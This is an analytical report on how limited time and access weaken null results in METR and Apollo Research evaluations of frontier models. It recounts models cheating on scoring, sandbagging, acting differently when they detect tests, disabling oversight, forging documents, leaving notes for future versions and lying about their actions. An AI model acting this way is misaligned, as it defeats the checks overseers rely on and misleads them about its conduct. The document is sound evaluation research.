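# Stating access and time limits in third-party AI evaluation reports

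## Why does a short or restricted test make a null result weak?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into a computer network, or carrying out long projects unsupervised. Some of these companies also let outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, test their models. Testing done before a model's public release is called pre-deployment evaluation.

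Two of the best-known evaluators are METR and Apollo Research. METR, a standalone nonprofit since 2023, focuses on what models can do on their own. In 2026 it published pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Apollo Research, a public benefit corporation since 2026, looks mainly for deception and attempts to evade human control. When developers release a model, they publish a system card, which is their own report on its abilities, risks and tests. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the company's pre-deployment evaluations by area.

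Evaluations often produce a null result, meaning the evaluator looked for an ability or behaviour and did not find it. How much this should reassure a reader depends on the evaluator's methods, time and access.

### Successes, failures and bounds

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a practice server, and it succeeds on the fortieth attempt. This shows that the model can do it, and the thirty-nine failures don't matter much. In a comment to the US standards agency NIST, Apollo Research defined red-teaming along these lines, as a deliberate search meant to show that a particular ability exists, without estimating how often it will appear in ordinary use.

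Forty failures out of forty would be much weaker evidence, because something other than the model may have caused them. The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps, and the scaffold may have bugs. The task itself may be broken. The run may also exhaust its time or its budget of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

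METR (2024) provides guidelines on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, settings or further training. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with underlying ability and a small repair removes it, though it can change a score a great deal. For example, the agent's code may accidentally cut off part of the task instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit its answer unchecked with plenty of token budget left. A "real" failure has no obvious repair, as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept or loses track of something it read earlier. METR also notes that a repair that helps on one task can do harm on another. An agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens.

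METR advises evaluators to fix spurious failures and run the task again, or else to count those runs as successes. Either way, somebody has to read the transcripts. METR described this scheme as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested by experiment, but the practical difficulty is clear. An evaluator in a hurry can count failures but may not have time to find out what caused them.

METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how large such an effect can be. It measures the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. METR estimated the horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, then read through failed runs and found seven faulty tasks, which either assumed tools the agent lacked or had ambiguous instructions. Without those seven, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. The change is well within METR's margin of error (75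 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), and METR warned that looking for flaws only among failures biases the correction upwards. Even so, a reader given only the raw score could not have seen the effect of the faulty tasks.

Successes also need checking, because a model may have memorised the answer or cheated. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, counting detected cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. METR treated neither figure as a robust measurement. Even so, an evaluator can confirm a success by reading one transcript, whereas confirming an inability means ruling out every other explanation for the failures.

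A null result therefore normally gives only a lower bound on ability. The model can do at least what it did in the test, but the result doesn't show how much more it could do. METR reported that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". An upper bound is a level that the model's ability does not exceed, and an evaluator needs an argument as well as a score to establish one.

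The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report uses several steps to support an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so a tight budget was probably not holding the model back. It tried two other scaffolds, and both seemed to do worse than its own, although it could not run them on exactly the same tasks. When it counted the cheating runs as successes, the estimate rose to 3 hours 50 minutes. It looked in the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and found none. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it could not check, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. With less time or access, METR could not have completed several of these steps, and it could not have supported the upper bound without them.

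### An invented example

A little probability shows how much the quality of the search matters. The numbers here are made up. Let p be the probability, before any testing, that a model has some dangerous ability, and let d be the probability that the test detects the ability if it is there. Assume no false alarms. A null result can then come about in two ways: the ability is present and the test misses it, with probability p(1 − d), or the ability is absent, with probability 1 − p. The probability that the model has the ability after a null result is therefore

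p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If p is 10%, 100 out of 1,000 models have the ability. A thorough test with d = 90% finds 90 of them and misses 10. Those 10 are among 910 null results, so the remaining probability is 1.1%. A rushed test with d = 40% misses 60, which are among 960 null results, so the remaining probability is 6.3%. Both evaluators would report "we did not find the ability", but the remaining probability would be nearly six times as high after the rushed test.

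The gap is wider in absolute terms for a reader who starts out more suspicious. With p at 50%, a null result lowers the probability to 9.1% after the thorough test and to 37.5% after the rushed one.

A null result from any test with d above zero makes it somewhat less likely that the model has the ability, and a null result from a good test makes it much less likely. The warning in Apollo Research's comment to NIST that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore too strong if taken literally. But Apollo's underlying concern still holds, because an evaluator often cannot tell a missing ability from a flawed experiment, which in the example means not knowing d.

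Repeating a weak test adds little if the second test shares the first one's flaws. Null results from two independent tests at d = 40% would lower the 10% to 3.8%, but tests that use the same faulty scaffold will tend to miss the same models.

### The facts from which a reader can judge d

Evaluators can seldom measure d directly, because they would need to run the test on models known to have the ability and count how often the test detects it. METR's guidelines suggest a similar check, which is to try the procedure on a "password-locked" model, trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. For a new model, readers mostly have to estimate d from the test conditions, which they can do only if the report states them.

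In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide the circumstances of an evaluation into model access, model information and evaluation time frame, which they also combine into proposed access levels. They argue that poor access produces false negatives when evaluators lack the tools that would have brought out an ability, and false positives when they lack the time to re-run a surprising result or the context to interpret it.

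Time is the easiest circumstance to state, and it needs two numbers. The access window is the period in which the evaluator can use the model, and working time is the hours the evaluator's staff put in. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing, so that a longer window means more expert hours, but if a report gives only the window, readers have to make that assumption themselves. They say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, build scaffolds to suit the model or re-run what failed. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives a similar account of its own testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Automated tests take a few days and give low confidence that they have reached the model's best performance. Tests with hand-made elicitation and some expert probing take one to two weeks, and the deepest assessments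 take several weeks. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could carry out the elicitation it recommends within a month.

A null result on an early checkpoint, or saved version, of a model is weaker evidence about the version the public gets, because developers keep changing the model until release. A longer testing window gives evaluators more time, but Charnock and colleagues note that it also makes the model more likely to change before release. Testing only the final checkpoint would avoid this problem, but Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that such testing could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development.

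Refusals and safeguards can hide an ability completely. If the model declines to answer or a filter blocks the reply, the evaluator learns about the safeguard but very little about what the model can do. UK AISI therefore asks for a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and a way to turn safeguards off. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the evaluator chooses, also raises d, because a small amount can remove refusals or teach the model to use its tools. Fine-tuning matters most when users will be able to fine-tune the model themselves or when someone might steal it.

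An evaluator who can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, can more easily tell whether the model could not do the task, declined it, or deliberately underperformed. Outside evaluators often see only a summary of that reasoning or none of it, which can make these cases hard to distinguish.

Information from the developer also raises d, if it is true. The developer's staff may know which prompts and tools get the best performance from the model, and their internal results can show that an outside score is suspiciously low. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR disclosed that it had not verified this, so readers who trust OpenAI less than METR did can discount the result.

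Elicitation effort can vary widely even when access is the same. One team may run a standard scaffold once, while another spends weeks reading failures and fixing them. When METR re-tested o1, more work on elicitation changed the result. A report can say how many scaffolds the evaluator tried, what token budget it allowed, and whether anyone read the failed runs. More effort does not always make the result more accurate, because evaluators who tune the set-up on the same tasks they later score will overestimate the model. UK AISI therefore uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. It also admits that its elicitation is far from the "ceiling" that a well-motivated actor could reach.

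The right to edit a report affects what readers learn, though not the test itself. If a developer can block an alarming finding, then for the public, the detection probability d is the chance that the test detects the ability and the finding is published. METR disclosed in its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said the review was meant to check confidentiality and did not change any conclusion.

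Strength on one of these points does not always make up for weakness on another. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities, the model's numerical weights for each possible next word, can partly offset a short testing window because they give steadier estimates from fewer runs. But extensive internal documents do not help an evaluator who has no time to read them. And an evaluator who can see only the model's outputs may be unable to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off), even with the full training data.

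### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and it may change how the model behaves. The model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well because it expects scrutiny. It might also behave badly when it otherwise wouldn't, because it believes the test is a simulation without consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score was AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic,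 OpenAI and Google). Because the researchers asked directly, the scores measure what a model can recognise when prompted. Counting how often models mention a test in their reasoning tends to underestimate recognition, because a model may recognise a test and not mention it.

A model that recognises a test may not act on that knowledge. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models change their behaviour unprompted, which they list as an open problem, but they cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of awareness shifted its safety-relevant behaviour.

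If models do hold back when they spot a test, a longer test of the same kind will not help much, because every run carries the same cues. If half of the models with the dangerous ability in the invented example would hold back throughout, d cannot rise above 50%, however long the evaluator works. A null result would then lower the probability that the model has the ability from 10% to no less than 5.3%. Extra time is useful here only if the evaluator spends it on something different, such as more realistic tasks.

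Evaluators can also examine the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier applied to the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. An outside evaluator can try this only with access to the model's internals. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had piloted full access of this kind on a closed commercial model.

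## What have METR's reports said about their time, access and effort?

METR's list of its model evaluations has fifteen reports, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR worked with the developer on twelve of them. The other three cover the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, and no company took part in them. METR accepts no payment for this work, although OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have given it access and tokens.

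In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR called its 2023 tests "informal pilots" and asked readers not to consider either model audited. METR has since disclosed far more about its testing conditions, but the amount of detail varies between reports. Its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives less than its post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did seven months earlier.

### o1-preview and o1

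OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1-preview and o1-mini gives METR's access dates. METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, three days before OpenAI published the card. So METR had two weeks with the early version and six days with the later one.

In a basic scaffold, both models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, although they seemed better than public models at planning and writing code in one step. METR then built a scaffold in which the two models advised other models. These agents roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time, running in METR's baseline scaffold. METR declined to state an upper bound because a little work had produced a large gain and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. It also said that its results underestimated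 what the models could do with more computation per task or a small amount of fine-tuning.

Slow or unreliable access can also undermine a result, and the number of days of access doesn't show whether this happened. METR's adapted o1-preview agent made real progress on two of seven hard AI research tasks. This was somewhat below the best public model's result, but OpenAI notes that problems with the speed of the API through which METR used o1-preview made the comparison imprecise.

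The version METR tested may also have mattered. In OpenAI's own hacking tests, a near-final o1-preview solved 26.7% of high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of professional-level ones, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. OpenAI calls the version METR received on 3 September only "o1-preview", so readers cannot tell whether it came before or after this improvement.

METR's test of the full o1 model later that year shows most clearly how effort can change a result. According to OpenAI, METR tested an earlier checkpoint, which seemed to do worse than a public model in a simple baseline scaffold. METR then adapted the scaffold, in part by having the agent choose among six options at each step. In the new scaffold, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the baseline scaffold, and about as well as humans who had two hours per task.

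The comparison favours o1, because only o1 got a tailored scaffold. In its earlier work on o1-preview, METR had found that such adaptations had smaller and mixed effects on other models. This suggests that o1's scaffold wouldn't have helped every model as much, but it doesn't show how well Claude would have done if METR had put the same effort into tailoring a scaffold to it.

METR did not consider even the improved score a good upper bound. It estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were spurious, including cases where the model misused the tools provided. If a hypothetical model failed 50 of 100 attempts and 35 of those failures were spurious, fixing them could raise its score from 50 to as much as 85. METR also didn't know what format OpenAI had trained o1 to use for calling tools. More testing time might have helped METR work around this, but OpenAI could have removed the problem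 by sharing the format.

OpenAI gives a single date range for all of o1's outside testers, October to early December 2024, and no separate dates for METR. METR published its own report on 31 January 2025, eight weeks after the model came out. Its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out more than four months after that model's release.

### GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3

METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release and published its post on release day, 27 February 2025, so any testing the post described had to fit into that week. These dates don't show how much of the week METR spent working.

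METR published its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4 April 2025, more than five weeks after Anthropic released the model, so release day was not the deadline. METR still called the evaluation "preliminary".

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025 and wrote in their system card that METR's work "spanned 15 days". This could mean the time between METR receiving access and finishing, or the days its staff spent testing. OpenAI also writes that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but that METR evaluated "earlier checkpoints". It doesn't explain whether METR received the launch candidates too late to test them, chose not to test them, or never received them.

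METR estimated time horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini, longer than it had projected from earlier trends. It also detected cheating by o3 in roughly 1% of attempts. In one task to speed up a computation, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer so that its program appeared implausibly fast.

This raised the question of whether o3 might also hide its abilities. METR saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in the outputs, but cautioned that it might not be visible there. Detecting it reliably would probably require seeing the model's internal reasoning. METR did not think its results indicated that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. But it declined to give a robust assurance of safety, because it thought the assurance outsiders can give is limited when they test a model's abilities only after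 training.

Token budgets belong in such disclosures because they let readers question comparisons between models, as one reader did in the public discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*. The reader noted that o3 had apparently received 16 million tokens per task and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2 million, and asked whether this explained some of the improvement. Lucas Sato of METR replied that METR had chosen 2 million as a limit high enough not to hold models back. Sato mostly did not expect a larger budget to help, but conceded that the choice might be out of date.

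In The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*, a former technical employee calls it bad practice for OpenAI to test checkpoints that it goes on developing. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said automated tests had helped the company find a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If OpenAI is right about o3, METR's findings should carry over to the released model. But OpenAI's own hacking scores for o1-preview show that the last changes before release are not always small.

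### DeepSeek and Qwen

METR's June 2025 report on six DeepSeek and Qwen models suggests that developers aren't responsible for all of these limits. The models were already public, so METR didn't have to wait for a developer or finish before a release. It ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks, or 1,048 runs per model, but spent only about one workday per model on elicitation. This was less than it had spent on some earlier models, and METR warned that a different scaffold might bring out much more ability.

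METR also reported technical limits. It had trouble running Qwen2.5-72B for longer because the outside service hosting the model was unreliable. It expected the other five models to gain little from a larger token budget. It also repeated a warning from the o3 report that METR's set-up could not reliably deal with a model that underperformed on purpose.

These limits bear on the report's main conclusion, that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024. METR estimated a time horizon of 31 minutes for R1-0528, the newest DeepSeek model, compared with 29 minutes for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 minutes for o1, both from late 2024. METR labelled the o1 figure "elicited", and o1 had benefited from a scaffold built around it, so some of its lead over DeepSeek may reflect METR's effort rather than the model's ability. The single workday is therefore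 relevant to anyone using these figures to judge how far Chinese developers trail American ones. The margins of error are also wide (13 to 64 minutes for R1-0528 and 18 to 82 for o1).

### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR drew a more ambitious conclusion from its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 than from its evaluation of o1, when it declined to say how capable the model might be. It argued that further incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to disaster by two specific routes: AI greatly accelerating AI research, or a model acquiring resources and evading shutdown on its own.

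METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two new kinds of evidence. An automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, and it also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about matters METR could not observe, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

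OpenAI's review removed material from the published report. Sato said that the cuts included details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. According to Sato, none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, but readers lost some of the evidence they might have used to check those conclusions.

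Three months later, METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| November 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR received an early checkpoint. |
| 5 | METR gained access to that checkpoint's chain of thought and sent OpenAI its assurance questions. |
| 7 | METR received another checkpoint, also with visible chain of thought. |
| 10 | OpenAI answered the most critical questions. |
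| 11 | METR learned that the 7 November checkpoint was to count as final. |
| 12 | METR learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests. |
| 14 | METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report to review. |

METR describes the evaluation as lasting two weeks, but the log shows that the main results came from a small part of that time. METR collected all results after the notice on 12 November, except those that clearly refer to an early checkpoint. That left two days before the preliminary report and a week before publication on 19 November. The earlier days were still useful, since METR found the seven faulty tasks by reading failed runs from an early checkpoint. METR does not say what the bug was or how much the results changed after the notice.

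METR also disclosed how little of the model's reasoning it had examined. It reviewed 81 transcripts with visible chain of thought, compared with the 385 runs it scanned for cheating. Only 31 of the 81 came from the kind of tasks used to calculate the time horizon, and 11 of those 31 came from an early checkpoint. An automated monitor flagged seven transcripts as possible deliberate underperformance, and METR's staff judged all seven to be false alarms. In earlier tests, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples, so it could miss real ones. METR called its evidence on this point weak and said that the model could probably recognise METR's tasks as tests.

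The number of attempts matters in the same way. METR gave the model two software projects that it estimated would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and the model failed all five attempts at each. Five attempts are few enough that a model with a 45% chance of success on each independent attempt would fail all five about one time in twenty. Only two of the five attempts at each project used the later checkpoint, and a model with that 45% success rate would fail both of those 30% of the time.

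METR also applied two corrections together, removing the faulty tasks and counting successful cheating as legitimate. This raised the time horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double the headline figure, with a margin of error from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR still considered that estimate far from concerning.

Another table in the report lists the developer assurances, which are unverified statements by OpenAI that METR relied on. METR pairs each group of statements with the assumption it supports, so a reader who doubts a statement can see which part of the argument depends on it. For example, OpenAI stated that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. If that were false, METR's review of the chain of thought would be much weaker evidence, but the model's successes on the tasks would still count. Other statements concern OpenAI's practices, such as not relying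 on the model for critical safety work.

METR projected that OpenAI's models might reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 in a bad case, then adopted a more cautious limit of 20 hours. It says that confidential information from OpenAI supports this limit, but the public can't assess that assurance because the information is undisclosed.

METR also attached a "note on independence", which it later repeated almost word for word for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the note, OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions, and only an informal understanding limited its review to confidentiality and intellectual property. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", but defended the arrangement as a useful trial of how outside evaluation might work.

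### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had better access by June 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its own Codex scaffold and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report, a broader assessment of risks at AI developers.

The measurement was still worse. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR noted that the wording of its prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

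The time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending almost entirely on how METR scored these runs. METR also tried discarding the runs, which gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The margin of error ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the top end. Longer access to the same tasks would not have settled which scoring method was right.

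METR considered none of its own three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion therefore depends partly on OpenAI's own measurements.

The post has no equivalent of the Codex-Max log. METR says more about the access it had than about how much it used that access, and does not state when it received the model, how long it tested, how many attempts it ran or what token budget it allowed.

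METR did describe a limit that more time would not remove. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But a future model that misbehaved less often might be safer, or might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot tell which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

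## What have Apollo Research's evaluations disclosed, and where do readers find it?

Apollo Research tests for the kind of concealment that METR said a traditional pre-deployment evaluation might miss. It mainly studies scheming, which it defines as an AI covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users do not share. OpenAI explains the method in its system card for o1. The model gets a task on a computer and a strongly worded goal. While working, it finds clear evidence that the people it works for want something else. It can adopt their goal or keep pursuing the one it was given, either openly or in secret. Apollo also tests whether models can sabotage AI research and whether they underperform on purpose.

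Unlike METR, Apollo does some of this work under contract. Its *18-month update* (2024) lists commercial contracts with governments and AI companies among Apollo's sources of income, alongside philanthropy.

Limits on time and access affect some of Apollo's findings more than others. A forged record is evidence of deception even in a short test, but a model may behave well only because it recognised the test.

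### o1 and Claude Opus 4

Most of Apollo's December 2024 results for o1 were positive, meaning that the model showed the behavior being tested. When Apollo gave o1 a goal and urged it to pursue that goal, it secretly altered data in 19% of runs and tried to disable its oversight in 5%. When Apollo gave it a goal without urging, it still altered data in 6%. In 37% of scenarios in another test, o1 followed its developer's goals when it believed it was being evaluated, then switched to its own when it believed it was in use with little oversight.

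OpenAI disclosed that Apollo could not see o1's chain of thought and instead prompted the model for short summaries of its reasoning. In follow-up interviews about its misconduct, o1 denied what it had done or invented explanations 99% of the time, so its summaries are weak evidence of why it acted, though the evidence of what it did doesn't depend on them. OpenAI also reported Apollo's warnings that the scenarios do not represent typical use and that the tests were not designed to measure catastrophic risk directly.

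The main limit on Apollo's evaluation of Claude Opus 4 was that it tested an early snapshot, which Anthropic contracted it to examine before the model's release in May 2025. Apollo found more strategic deception in the snapshot than in any frontier model it had studied. The snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later versions of itself, although Apollo thought none of these efforts would have worked in practice. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, even within Anthropic.

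Anthropic published this advice in its system card and explained why the released model might differ from the snapshot Apollo tested. The snapshot deferred too readily to harmful instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), a severe flaw that Anthropic had not yet addressed. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic still called the increase in deception over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

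A flaw this large can also keep evaluators from finding smaller ones, because they keep running into it. Results from Apollo's tests on the final model would have helped, but Anthropic had none. It relied on similar scenarios of its own and concluded that the final model behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models". In the online discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, one participant called it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again for the final version.

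Apollo Research compared the released model with the snapshot after the release, in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. Without strong urging, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot, but still more often than any Claude Sonnet model. With strong urging, the rate did not change significantly. Anthropic was right that the model had improved, but on these tests it was not in line with Anthropic's Sonnet models.

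In the same post, Apollo Research disclosed that it had advised against deployment without knowing how Anthropic had trained the model, which safety level applied to it or what protections would accompany its release. Apollo remained unsure whether its advice had been adequate or too cautious. It suggested a more precise version, which warned that everyday users would probably encounter some deception and recommended further investigation and safety training before deployment. The missing information made the recommendation harder to justify, but did not cast doubt on the deception Apollo saw. Apollo's summary in the system card does not mention that it lacked this information.

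### Two accounts of GPT-5

Apollo's evaluation of GPT-5 appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and in a later Apollo Research post, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. Apollo had revised some of its analysis by the time it wrote the post, so OpenAI's editing does not explain every difference between the two versions.

| | OpenAI's system card | Apollo Research's post |
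|---|---|---|
| Rate of deceptive actions | About 4% for GPT-5, 8% for o3 | 2.46% for GPT-5, 5.12% for o3 |
| Access to GPT-5's reasoning | "Rate-limited" | No limit mentioned |
| Length of testing | Not stated | Not stated |
| Link between awareness and behaviour | Some evidence that GPT-5 behaves better when it suspects a test | No longer considered clear evidence |
| Main caveat | Hard to tell honesty from an effort to pass the test | GPT-5 may behave better in Apollo's tests than in real use |

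OpenAI's summary keeps the main caveat and contains the only access limit in either text, but it lacks Apollo's later correction about evaluation awareness. In the system card, GPT-5 showed awareness of being tested less often in the runs where it deceived, which suggested that it behaved better when it noticed a test. Apollo then analysed 3,110 samples with improved grading and found only a tiny overall correlation (−0.051, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Differences between the test environments explained this correlation, and Apollo found no significant relationship within most individual environments. Such a correlation can arise if some scenarios look more like tests and also provoke less deception, even if noticing the test changes nothing.

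OpenAI added a section to the system card in April 2026 but left the earlier interpretation in place. Someone who reads only the card will therefore find an interpretation Apollo has withdrawn.

Apollo's post also shows how much these rates depend on the definition of deception. In one coding test, a stricter definition cut the rate from 57% to 2.1%. GPT-5 did not improve on o3 in every test. When honest measurements could lead regulators to shut down the model's organisation, GPT-5 reported false values in 21% of runs with a strongly worded goal, compared with 1% for o3. OpenAI's text about this test gives GPT-5's rate but not o3's.

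The underlying concern remained after the correlation was withdrawn. Apollo found that in 48% of samples GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded, and in 14% it recognised a test of its alignment (roughly, whether its goals and conduct match what its developers intend).

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Apollo's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, showed no strategic deception by the model, while other models in the comparison had rates as high as 12% on some tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also referred unambiguously to being tested 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. In at least some cases, it was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed high awareness of being tested. Apollo said it could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low deception rates. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* quotes Apollo's caveat,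 and Fortune (2025) also reported it.

It is harder to find out how long Apollo had access. Anthropic writes that Apollo and UK AISI supplied their initial findings "on fairly short notice". UK AISI's summary dates its access to 22 September, a week before release, but Apollo's gives no date. Charnock and colleagues report that both had less than a week, citing the system card, but the card's section on outside testing does not state this for Apollo. The card is also inconsistent about which version they tested. Anthropic says it shared "late" snapshots, while the summaries describe "an early snapshot". Anthropic did say it found no significant differences between these snapshots and the final model on the behaviours under study.

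Anthropic argued that evaluation awareness did not undermine its evidence that the model was generally safe. The model had behaved similarly in training, testing and pilot use, and it tended to voice suspicion in scenarios a person would also have found odd. Many less obvious tests consistently drew no such remarks. Because the model could recognize a test without mentioning it, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity.

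### Claude Opus 4.6

Four months later, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before Anthropic released the model. In preliminary testing it saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo declined because it judged that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time. In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

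UK AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of the same model, Opus 4.6. It published a finding of no sabotage of safety research, along with reasons its tests might have missed some, including the model's awareness of being evaluated. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5. How often a model mentions being evaluated can therefore be a misleading measure of how well it recognises tests. The rate also seems to depend heavily on the scenarios, since Apollo saw frequent remarks about evaluation in its own preliminary tests.

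People can easily quote a qualified result without its qualification. By withholding its conclusion, Apollo gave them no such result to quote, but it also discarded some information. A model as openly deceptive as the early Opus 4 snapshot would probably have stood out even in preliminary testing, so the absence of egregious behaviour does provide a little information.

In the body of the Opus 4.6 system card, Apollo's statement has its own subsection, which Anthropic opens by saying that the work was inconclusive. The abstract calls Opus 4.6 "a well-aligned model", a judgement based on Anthropic's other evidence, and does not mention that Apollo had declined to assess it. A LessWrong post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, complains that Anthropic buried the outcome as a "procedural footnote". That is unfair to the body of the card, but it fits the abstract better.

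### What Apollo has said about later models

Apollo Research indexes its system-card evaluations in *Scheming research*. The sixteen entries run from GPT-4o in August 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Several identify the version tested as an early or near-final checkpoint, but none states how long Apollo tested or what access it had. The entry for Opus 4.6 records that Apollo declined to assess the model but omits the reason, which is given in Anthropic's system card.

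Apollo's recent conclusions compare new models with older ones. Apollo did not find evidence that GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the baseline models. Such comparisons help with flaws that affect every model equally, such as an unrealistic scenario. They help less with evaluation awareness, because newer models may recognise more of the tests. If they do, an equally low deception rate is weaker evidence that they are safe. In May 2026 Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed.

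### The case for access to model internals

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with the AI auditing organisation AVERI, argues that behaviour alone is losing value as evidence because models increasingly recognise tests and do not always write down their suspicion. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested 6.5% of the time, while the model put such awareness into words 0.8% of the time.

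Apollo's strongest evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Unlike the GPT-5 correlation, this experiment changed awareness directly and measured the effect. To run it, an evaluator must be able to edit the model's reasoning, which standard access does not allow.

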